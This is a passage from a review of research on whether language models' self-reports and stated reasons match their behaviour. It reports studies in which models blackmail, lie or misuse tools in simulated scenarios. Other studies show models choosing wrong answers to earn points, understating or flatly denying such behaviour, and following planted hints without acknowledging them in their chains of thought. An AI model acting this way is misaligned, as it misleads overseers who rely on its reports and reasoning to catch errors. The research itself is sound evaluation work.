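Answers to open-ended questions can vary even when the questions aren't about the model itself. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity between its answers was 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, 0.75 for descriptive ones, and 0.66 over all 44 questions. A request to describe one's experience may simply allow a wider range of replies than a familiar debate about mathematics.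 Balani and Panda list this among the possible explanations and say their design cannot distinguish between them.

The paper also claims that the three groups do not overlap, but in its own figures, a question about whether some code was correct had an instability of 0.187, slightly above the 0.181 for free will. The main contrast still holds, because even the most stable question about experience scored 0.295. For this one model and this one opening, replies about experience varied more, but the study does not show that they contradicted each other more.

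### Reordered and reworded questionnaires

A much larger experiment, called PERSIST, changed the input on purpose. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The abstract gives 25 models, while the methods section gives 23. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 71 statements applied to them. The statements came from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, and the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

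The researchers used 250 random orders of the statements and 100 sets of paraphrases. Most runs used a temperature of zero, so random sampling should explain little of the variation. The order could still matter because the models answered one statement at a time, with earlier statements and answers in the conversation, so a new order changed the text before each statement.

According to the abstract, reordering alone shifted personality scores by an average of 20 percent of the scale, or about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters gave answers with a standard deviation above 0.4.

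If a model answers 4 in eight out of ten orders and 5 in the other two, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.4. That is a lot when ranking two models that differ by a quarter of a point on one statement, but it matters much less when checking whether a model tends to agree with the statement.

Other results depended on model size. Rewording the statements caused less variation than reordering them in models under 50 billion parameters, but more in larger models. Keeping the earlier conversation made the smaller models less consistent and the larger ones more consistent. These comparisons included only four larger models, against 19 smaller ones, so they provide little evidence about the kind of model that most people use.

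Tosato and colleagues found that having models reason before answering did not significantly change the overall variation in their ratings on the standard questionnaires, though variation tended to rise in the smallest and largest reasoning models. On a version of the questionnaires adapted to language models, variation rose overall. In the reasoning texts, the models gave different justifications for the same statement in different runs, and these led to different ratings, which may explain the increase. Meanwhile, the models' uncertainty about each next token fell, so a model can look more certain within each run and still be less consistent across runs.

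The reasoning experiments used a temperature of 0.6. If the temperature was zero in the comparison runs without reasoning, some of the extra variation would come from random sampling.

Asking for an explanation can have a similar effect. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had models translate words such as "possible" into numerical probabilities. For several recent models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, asking for an explanation made the number for "possible" vary much more between trials, though their numbers for nearly every other word hardly varied. The paper suggests that explaining may bring up several interpretations of the word, and different trials then follow different ones.

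Statements like "is talkative" may make little sense for a computer program, but this does not seem to be the main cause of the unstable answers. Tosato and colleagues rewrote such statements to fit a language model, for example as "I generate lengthy, detailed responses", and the rewritten statements produced more variation than the originals.

Other questionnaire studies report very stable results. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. This does not necessarily conflict with PERSIST. The 0.965 is for whole scales, which average the answers to several statements, and random errors partly cancel in an average. If the answers to ten statements each have a standard deviation of 0.4 and their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The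 correlation also depends on how much the models differ from each other. If one model averages 4.5 and another 2.0, errors of 0.13 will practically never reverse their order.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) retested 41 models after eight months and found a similar split between overall scores and single statements. Scores on two broad dimensions correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with the original scores. A measure calculated for each statement correlated at 0.54 with its original values when the wording was the same, and at 0.39 when the statements were paraphrased. Someone who uses a questionnaire to describe a model should therefore trust the overall profile more than any single answer. These correlations don't show whether the profile predicts what the model does.

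Assigned roles can also make a model's self-ratings more or less stable. In PERSIST, telling a model to answer as a Buddhist monk reduced variation, and giving it a persona with schizophrenia increased it. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play assigned characters in long conversations and found that how far into the conversation a rating was given explained none of the variation in their self-ratings. So PERSIST's finding that conversation history makes small models' self-ratings less stable doesn't hold in every setting.

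### A tool that promises relief

In March 2026, Szeider kept the question and the task the same and changed only a piece of nearby text. In this experiment, described earlier, four models working on an impossible task lowered their rating of strain by an average of 1.17 points after using a tool that only claimed to reset their processing state. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all at a temperature of zero.

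The table gives the average change in the rating from the call that used the tool to the next call.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief wording in description only | Relief wording in response only | Relief tool, with instruction to ignore the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.48 (few uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | tool never used |
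| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

The neutral tool, which only reported that the system was running normally, tested whether any break from failed submissions lowers the rating. It had little effect in most models. The evidence for a special effect of the relief tool is weakest for GPT-5.1, where the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant. GPT-5.1's average rating was only about 2 when it used the relief tool, so the rating had little room to drop.

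Because the models chose when to use a tool, they may have used it when their ratings happened to be unusually high, in which case the next rating would tend to be lower anyway. Szeider argues that the neutral tool controls for this, because the models chose when to use that one too. But only the relief tool's description included an instruction for models to use it when they noticed elevated strain, so they may have picked different moments for the two tools. Calling both tools at fixed steps would solve this.

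Comparing whole sessions avoids much of the problem, because it does not depend on the moment a model picked. Grok 4's average rating rose by 1.26 points between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth in sessions with the relief tool, and by 2.78 points in sessions with the neutral one. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 also rose clearly less with the relief tool. Gemini's rose by almost the same amount in both, 0.62 points with the relief tool and 0.75 with the neutral one.

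Szeider ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a set-up at a time to see which part matters. The relief tool had a description, which the model could read before using the tool, and a response, which the model received afterwards. When Szeider kept the original description but used a plainer response, ratings fell by 1.29 points on average, about as much as with the full tool. When he kept only the original response, GPT-5.1's ratings didn't change and Gemini's fell as much as before. He concludes that the description is the main cause of the drop.

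However, the plainer texts still suggested some relief. The replacement description included an offer to reset the processing state and provide "a fresh start", and the replacement response reported a reset. The ablation therefore compares stronger and weaker suggestions of relief, and it cannot fully isolate the effect of either text.

Szeider also tested whether the models were simply following instructions. He added a passage to the system prompt telling them to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the relief tool. Gemini's figure of −2.41 looks too large, because the statistical method weighted each run equally and one run contained many uses with almost no change. The plain average was −1.71. Opus 4.5 never used the tool in its ten runs, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely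 for a firm result, so the evidence that the instruction doesn't stop ratings from falling comes from two models.

The models also had to describe their state in a word or two, such as "frustrated" or "hopeful". The share of positive descriptions rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent after the relief tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who read only these words would have seen little of the effect that appeared in the numbers.

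Szeider offers two readings, that the rating merely followed the description or that the description changed the model's internal condition as a placebo might. The ablation does not help to choose between them, because placebos also work through what a doctor tells the patient. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared numerical self-ratings with measurements inside models and found that the ratings were not specific to a single emotional state. So even if something inside the model does change, a lower "aversiveness" rating may not be specifically about aversiveness.

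Developers can run a version of this test on their own systems. Suppose a company lets an AI agent continue without human review when its stated confidence is above 80. The company could insert a message saying "calibration complete" and change nothing else. If the stated confidence rises, the company should not use it to decide when a person needs to step in. Szeider suggests relying more on behaviour, such as whether the agent's answers stay the same when someone rephrases the question and how often they are correct.

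### Repeated requests for reasons

The experiments so far cover standing self-descriptions and state reports. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) took repeat measurements of self-explanations from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, a model matched a client to a financial advisor, and in the other, it rated how risky a user's prompt was. Each time, the model also had to list, in order, the three factors that most influenced its answer.

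The researchers sent the same input again and counted how many of the three positions in the list had changed. When models could name the factors in their own words, 93 percent of positions changed in the advisor task and 86 percent in the risk task. When models had to choose from a fixed list of 18 client details or eight kinds of risk, only about 24 percent changed in either task.

Most of the difference probably comes from wording. If a model writes "annual income" once and "yearly earnings" the next time, the free-text count treats this as a change. The 24 percent figure is a better measure of how often the reasons themselves changed, but it also includes changes of order. If a model lists income, age and savings, and then income, savings and age, two of the three positions count as changed even though the reasons are the same.

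Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations, even at the temperature of zero used in the study, where one might expect almost no variation.

The bank in the loan example could use a fixed list of factors to make its letters more consistent. A reason that refers to one field in the application would also be easier to test. But Pawar and colleagues warn that a repeatable list is not evidence that the model's decisions depend on the factors in it.

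*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* also repeated its experiments, running each one five times at a temperature of zero. Its measures of explanation quality varied by less than 5 percent, but they are averages over whole datasets and could stay almost the same while the explanation for a particular pair of records changed.

Changing the style of the prompt made a much larger difference. The models scored each feature of the records by its importance, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of features in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs match and 0 if half do. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, tau was often between 0 and 0.5 across prompt styles, meaning that only 50 to 75 percent of feature pairs kept their order. A reader of one such ranking should not attach much meaning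 to whether a feature came second or fourth.

Newer models still vary between runs, including on ordinary tasks. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models repeatedly sort 100 pieces of customer feedback into themes, and scored how much the themes changed between runs, with 0 meaning no change. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.706, so on average more than half of the themes changed between two runs. Since the models were not describing themselves in this task, variation in a model's stated reasons may come from how it writes open-ended text in general, rather than from a particular weakness in describing itself.

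Some self-descriptions are stable even though nobody outside the developer can check them. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026) reports 60 experiments in which six types of model described their own architecture. Separate sessions often produced the same technical vocabulary and the same division into reasoning, memory, routing, verification and control. The researchers had no access to the models' weights or the code that runs them. The models may have described their real design or repeated ideas common in published work on AI. An engineer who needs to know how one of these models works would still have to ask its developer.

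## Experiments that compare what models say they do with what they do

Users can check a model's claims about its behaviour more easily than its account of its architecture. If a model says it would not give in to pressure, a researcher can pressure it a few hundred times and count how often it gives in. Several research groups have made this comparison on a large scale. They ask models to describe how they generally behave, measure that behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two.

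Suppose a model estimates that it would abandon a correct answer if the user objected 5 percent of the time in history, 10 percent in law and 15 percent in physics. The measured rates are 20, 40 and 60 percent. The estimates correlate perfectly with the measured rates, which are four times as high in each subject, but they are 30 points too low on average. Researchers therefore use the correlation to see whether a model can tell where it behaves worse, and the averages to see whether it understates the problem. If the model answers 0 percent for every subject, its answers don't show where it behaves worse.

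Researchers can also compare what models say with what they do across different models. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits. They contrast the models' claims to be precise and kind with the known tendency of language models to invent facts and flatter users. That tendency is general, but a company choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that rates itself as more precise makes fewer mistakes.

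### Personality scores and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personality questionnaires predict what models do. Twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled in the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some cards carried a penalty. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. Other tasks measured social stereotypes and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

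About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. If there were no real links, only about 5 percent should pass the usual test of significance, so some self-ratings probably did vary with behaviour. But only 52 percent of the significant links went in the direction known from studies of people, and chance would give 50 percent. A user who relied on human psychology to interpret the self-ratings would therefore have been wrong about as often as right. The one clear exception was the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, for which 82 percent of the links had the expected direction.

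The researchers also assigned models a persona, for example by describing them as agreeable, and tested how well a model's scores predicted whether the persona was active. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was active by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion, multiplied the odds by only about 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The results varied somewhat with the persona's wording. At least one wording had a detectable effect on sycophancy, but it was far smaller than the effect on self-ratings.

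A company that instructs a model to be a cautious assistant and then asks it whether it is cautious will therefore probably get the answer "yes", even if the instruction has hardly changed the model's behavior. *The Personality Illusion*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also reports that post-training makes self-described personalities more consistent and more socially desirable. Both changes could make a model's answers more convincing to the company without making them more accurate.

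These results do not rule out that better questions could predict behaviour. Agreeableness is a broad trait, and broad traits only weakly predict specific acts, even in people. The tests also included only non-reasoning models. But a poor match between traits and tasks may not fully explain the results. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' agreement with individual preference statements to their choices in corresponding situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher self-ratings were associated with less of the behaviour.

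### More specific questions, and the same conversation

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested 11 models with more specific questions. Following the Theory of Planned Behavior from psychology, the researchers asked about a model's attitude to a particular behaviour and its intention to engage in it, rather than how agreeable it was. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, and checked whether a model's answers and its behaviour changed together. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation for half of the experiment and in separate conversations for the other half.

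The table gives the main correlation for each task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in either set-up, with correlations no larger than 0.07. Specific questions therefore predicted behaviour better, but for sycophancy only when the answers were still in the conversation. The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was uncorrelated (−0.02). This suggests that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. Once "I would keep my answer" is in the input, the model may simply continue in line with it.

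Asking a model at the start of a chat whether it will point out mistakes may make it somewhat more likely to do so in that chat. But its answer is poor evidence of what it will do in a later chat, or for another user who never asks. For any test meant to predict behaviour in real use, the researchers recommend asking about the behaviour and observing it in separate conversations.

The correlations for implicit bias were negative. Stronger statements in favour of unbiased judgement went with more stereotyped associations, and this held across conversations. The statements would mislead anyone who took them at face value, but a reader who knew about the reversal could use them to predict the bias.

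Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. The correlation fell most, from +0.72 to −0.14, in a Qwen model the same size as the exception in the study by Han and colleagues.

A new random seed may hardly change a model's disposition, which would leave little variation for its self-reports to track. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 30 detailed personas. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but the correlation did not return in any of the nine models that had lost it.

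### Questions about AI agents in general

A model's prediction about itself can be accurate without coming from self-knowledge. If most assistants give in more easily on law questions than on history questions, a model can use that general pattern to predict its own behaviour reasonably well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar controlled for this by asking the same questions about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general".

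Their 12 model entries consisted of six small to medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning phase. The nine evaluations measured:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- accuracy on exam questions
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- misusing tools under pressure
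- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking rules for an insistent customer
- handing such a customer over to a human agent
- harmful acts such as blackmail in simulated company scenarios

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation about objections, a condition is an exam subject such as law, and the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The model estimates this rate, and the correlation shows whether its estimates are higher for subjects where it gives in more often. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation for each model and evaluation, then averaged the results.

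| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model's own measured rates in other conditions, question about itself | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, question about the model itself | +0.24 |
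| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

Direct self-reports were almost useless when models saw only a description. Showing a model the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, but the question about AI agents in general reached +0.28. That difference is too small to show that the general question is better, but asking about "you" brought no measurable advantage.

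It is less certain that the general question yields a higher correlation than the question about the model itself when models see only a description (+0.16 against +0.04). In a follow-up with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions so that the word "you" could appear only in the final question. The correlations were then +0.06 for the general question and +0.07 for the one about the model itself. Both versions support the finding that a model's answers about itself are no better than its answers about AI in general.

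Another check compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every other model. When models could see the exact items, their predictions correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Predictions based on self-knowledge should have matched a model's own behaviour much better than that of other models. In a smaller test on exam accuracy, five other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B's strong and weak subjects with correlations from +0.29 to +0.50, while Llama's own predictions correlated at only +0.07.

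In the study, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models. A developer with a new model might therefore learn more from measurements of similar models than from asking the new one about itself.

The answers may still reflect a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the other models' average behaviour, predictions based on the exact items still correlated at +0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the evaluations of demographic bias and giving in to objections, and some of it could reflect a good reading of the items rather than knowledge of the model. In preliminary data, models' predictions also seemed to contain specific information about their own exam accuracy and tool misuse, but this effect disappeared on the final test data.

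The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. All of these results are about general tendencies, and explanations of single answers do carry some information about how a model will behave.

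### How much there was to predict

A low correlation can also come from poor measurements of behaviour. If a model gives in 30 percent of the time and the researcher tests it on 20 questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction would not match the measurements exactly.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. It equals the square root of the measured behaviour's reliability, just as a report's unreliability limits how well it can predict behaviour. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. In the remaining data, the median prediction based on exact items reached 27 percent of its ceiling, and the median direct self-report reached 0 percent. Measurement noise therefore explains little of the failure.

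The researchers also estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the specific share is

1 − (r / c)²

For exam accuracy this share was only about 0.04, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. Even a model with excellent self-knowledge could hardly beat a general estimate there, so failing to beat one is little evidence of poor self-knowledge. For the airline's booking rules the share was about 0.97, which left much more room for self-knowledge to help, but the correlation for direct self-reports was +0.01.

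### A bias in the model's favour

Models gave more favourable estimates when the question asked about "you" than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates higher.

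Direct self-reports also understated the measured rates. The largest gap was for misusing tools under pressure, where self-reports were 42 percentage points too low on average. Some answers became less accurate when the researchers explained precisely which behaviour they were measuring. One Gemini model's estimate of its average rate of choosing a wrong answer for extra points fell from 75 percent to zero when the question named the behaviour openly.

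A model's answer about its own behavior may be a recited rule. In the follow-up on wording, 72 percent of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when the researchers changed only the subject of the question to AI in general. If a compliance officer asks a model whether it would break a policy, the answer could be the policy restated in the first person, which is no evidence that the model follows it.

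Asking about AI in general removes much of the bias, but does not reliably produce accurate estimates. For wrong answers chosen to earn points, the general estimates were 31 points too high, while the estimates about "you" were only 2 points too low. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was about the same size for both questions. Blandfort and Pawar added their analysis of the flattering shift after seeing the test results, so it still needs independent replication.

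### Stable answers that predict little

Repeating the questions would not have exposed these failures, because the repeated answers led to largely consistent predictions. Blandfort and Pawar divided the answers into two halves, compared the predictions from each, and found a split-half reliability between 0.8 and 0.95. In test theory, a reliability of 0.8 would allow a correlation with behaviour of up to about 0.89, but the correlation for the direct self-reports was only +0.04.

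As with the loan reports, repeating the question cannot remove a bias that all the runs share. Asking several other models adds little protection, because they may all have learned the same general picture of a well-behaved assistant in training. When asked about tool misuse, every model in the study gave the same denial every time.

Comparisons between models show a similar pattern. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that questionnaire scores were very stable but had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. Noise in the human ratings limited the highest possible correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, so it cannot explain such a low figure. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

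One of the traits was verbosity, which a computer can check by counting words. The correlation between self-rated verbosity and the number of words a model produced was 0.12. With only 25 models, the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be from −0.23 to 0.47. Still, reading a few of a model's replies is a better way to find out whether it writes short ones than asking it.

### Training a model on its own record

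If models lack a record of their own behaviour, developers could try to provide one through training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models on measurements of each model's tendency to say "yes", defined as how much more often it affirmed something when the affirmative answer was "yes" than when it was "no". After training, all four models predicted this tendency better, including on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

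But the training also changed the tendency, by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and about 5 points in Gemma-4-31B. A model can thus learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training, but no longer behave that way afterwards. The developer then has to measure the behaviour again, and training on the new measurements may change it once more. Gemma's small shift suggests that the problem is manageable in some cases.

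The improvement also did not spread consistently to the other evaluations, and some apparent gains arose because the trained model had become more similar to other models and therefore easier to predict. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. For a model, predicting a single reply seems to be a different skill from estimating how often it does something across many situations.

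### The limits of benchmark behaviour

These studies measure behaviour only on tests. A model may recognise a test and act differently than it would with a real customer, and the controls in *Strangers to Themselves* cannot detect this. In the scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of the 24 conditions, with 20 runs each. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave these results out of the correlations because there was no variation to predict. An answer of "I would never do that" would have been correct on this test, so the averages exclude some cases in which a denial matched the measured behaviour. It is unknown whether that answer would also be correct in a real company.

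When a task involves many steps, a weak prediction could also reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction. In the airline evaluation, the model saw only the opening of the task when it made its prediction, not how the customer would argue or what the booking system would return, and an episode could last up to 40 steps. The evaluation also had only seven test conditions, too few to estimate a correlation precisely for any one model.

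This excuse applies less to the blackmail scenarios, where the models saw the complete instructions and all the emails before predicting what they would do. Most still answered close to zero, even though some of them often took the harmful action.

Watching a model in similar situations was not a reliable substitute either. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured behaviour in those. The results correlated with behaviour on the original tests at only +0.14 on average, although for the blackmail scenarios the correlation was +0.56. The new scenarios often lacked the pressure of the originals. A company that wants to know how a model handles insistent customers should therefore test it on conversations as close as possible to its own, rather than rely on a general benchmark score.

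### Stated confidence and measured accuracy

Confidence is probably the self-description that people act on most often, and researchers can compare each rating with whether the answer was right.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on questions they answered by searching for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave confidence close to its accuracy in the standard condition and was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

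Correcting a model's average confidence would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a model is right 82 percent of the time but always states 98 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This model scores 0.173, where lower is better. If it always stated 82 percent instead, its average confidence would be right, but the user still could not tell which answers were wrong, and the score would improve only to 0.148.

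Models differ in whether their confidence ratings help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify an author's age group from writing. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were no better, or were even worse. Average confidence differed reliably between the models, so a rating mostly reflected which model gave it. This was a single, unusual task, and results on ordinary questions are better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, although the ratings varied too little with the difficulty of the question.

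A buyer also cannot assume that the most accurate model gives the most useful confidence ratings. On the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of 15 models did not have the best Brier score. Several models scored worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence, while two scored better than the human tester. Scores generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but newer models were not always better.

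When the ratings do track accuracy, they may largely reflect how hard the question is. In the exam evaluation by Blandfort and Pawar, models saw the questions and estimated their own chance of being right. Averaged by subject, these estimates correlated with accuracy at +0.43, and the models' estimates for AI agents in general correlated at +0.40. Such estimates can be good enough for deciding which answers to check, since a hard question is worth checking whether it is hard for one model or for AI agents in general.

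An organisation can test whether a model's ratings of its own answers track accuracy by recording each rating and later noting whether the answer was right. If answers rated 95 are wrong about as often as answers rated 85, the organisation should not use the ratings to choose which answers a person reviews. A rule that sends every answer rated below 80 to a reviewer will catch few wrong answers if the model rates nearly all of them above 90.

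## Experiments on the reasons given for a single answer

An applicant who asks why a bank's model refused her loan wants the reason for that refusal, not an estimate of how the model usually behaves. Researchers cannot read the true reason directly from the network and compare it with the explanation, so they test the explanation indirectly. Some deliberately introduce an influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Others check whether the explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer a slightly changed case.

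### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the features in their chains of thought.

Chen, Benton and colleagues later tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

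Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with four options and no hint.
2. The software picks one of the three wrong options at random and asks the question again with a hint that points to it. One hint claims that a Stanford professor believes this is the answer. Another claims that it comes from unauthorised access to the answer key.
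3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the answer.
4. For these cases only, another model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) puts the score in a formula. Let F be the set of questions where the model did not choose the hinted option before the hint but did choose it afterwards. Then

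score = (number of questions in F whose explanation names the hint) / (number of questions in F)

If a hint changes 100 answers and 70 of the explanations mention it, the score is 0.70. The other 30 explanations may contain no false statements, but they are incomplete because they leave out something that changed the answer.

In Young's test, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate also varied by hint, from 79.4 percent for the stolen answer key to 53.9 percent for the professor and 35.5 percent, the lowest, for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. In a product that carries notes from one conversation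 to the next, an old answer could therefore influence a new one without appearing in the stated reason.

Many users see only the final answer. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so a short final answer that gave no reasons would also count as not mentioning the hint. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer does not learn about the hint.

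### Hints and current models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated a hint test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in October 2026 (*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*). Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly. The simple hint was a wrong answer, labelled as the answer, in a block of data about the question.

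All eleven models chose the hinted option more often when given the hint, and their reasoning often did not acknowledge the hint. The researchers measured this by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracting the share on which it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for both Nemotron 3 and gpt-oss-120b, and 38 points for GPT-5.5.

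A model that often follows hints does not necessarily leave them out of its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple hint most often, but the share of followed hints that it didn't acknowledge was in the middle of the group. GPT-5.5 had the highest such share, although it followed hints only moderately often. A buyer needs to know both how often a model follows hints and how often it acknowledges the ones it follows. If a model follows 40 percent of hints and acknowledges nine in ten of them, 4 percent of its answers have an unmentioned cause. For a model that follows only 10 percent and acknowledges none, the figure is 10 percent.

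The researchers also tried hints that a model had to decode, for example by turning letters into numbers and adding them. Most models then followed hints without acknowledging them at close to the no-hint rate. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the decoding. This supports an argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that when a model cannot do a calculation in one pass through the network, it has to write down the steps, where a reader can see them. The experiment does not show whether models that ignored the complex hints were unable to decode them or were less inclined to use them after reasoning about them.

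The result is reassuring about influences that require calculation. But a name or postcode on a loan application needs no decoding, so it is more like the simple hint than the complex one.

### What counts as mentioning a hint

The rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young used two methods on the same 10,276 cases. The first counted certain keywords as acknowledgement, sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, and gave a rate of 82.6 percent. In the second, which produced the figures above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and the rate was 69.7 percent. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3 percent with the first method and 53.9 percent with the second. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the first method and seventh by the second.

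DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The two scores therefore don't show that the model had become more faithful.

Faithfulness is harder to judge when a chain of thought mentions a hint and then dismisses it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) sorts reasoning by whether it relied on the biasing feature, mentioned but discarded it, or did not mention it. If the answer shifted toward the bias, the paper counts only reasoning that relied on the feature as faithful. A chain of thought that dismisses a professor's opinion and then gives the professor's answer might mislead a reader more than one that never mentions the professor.

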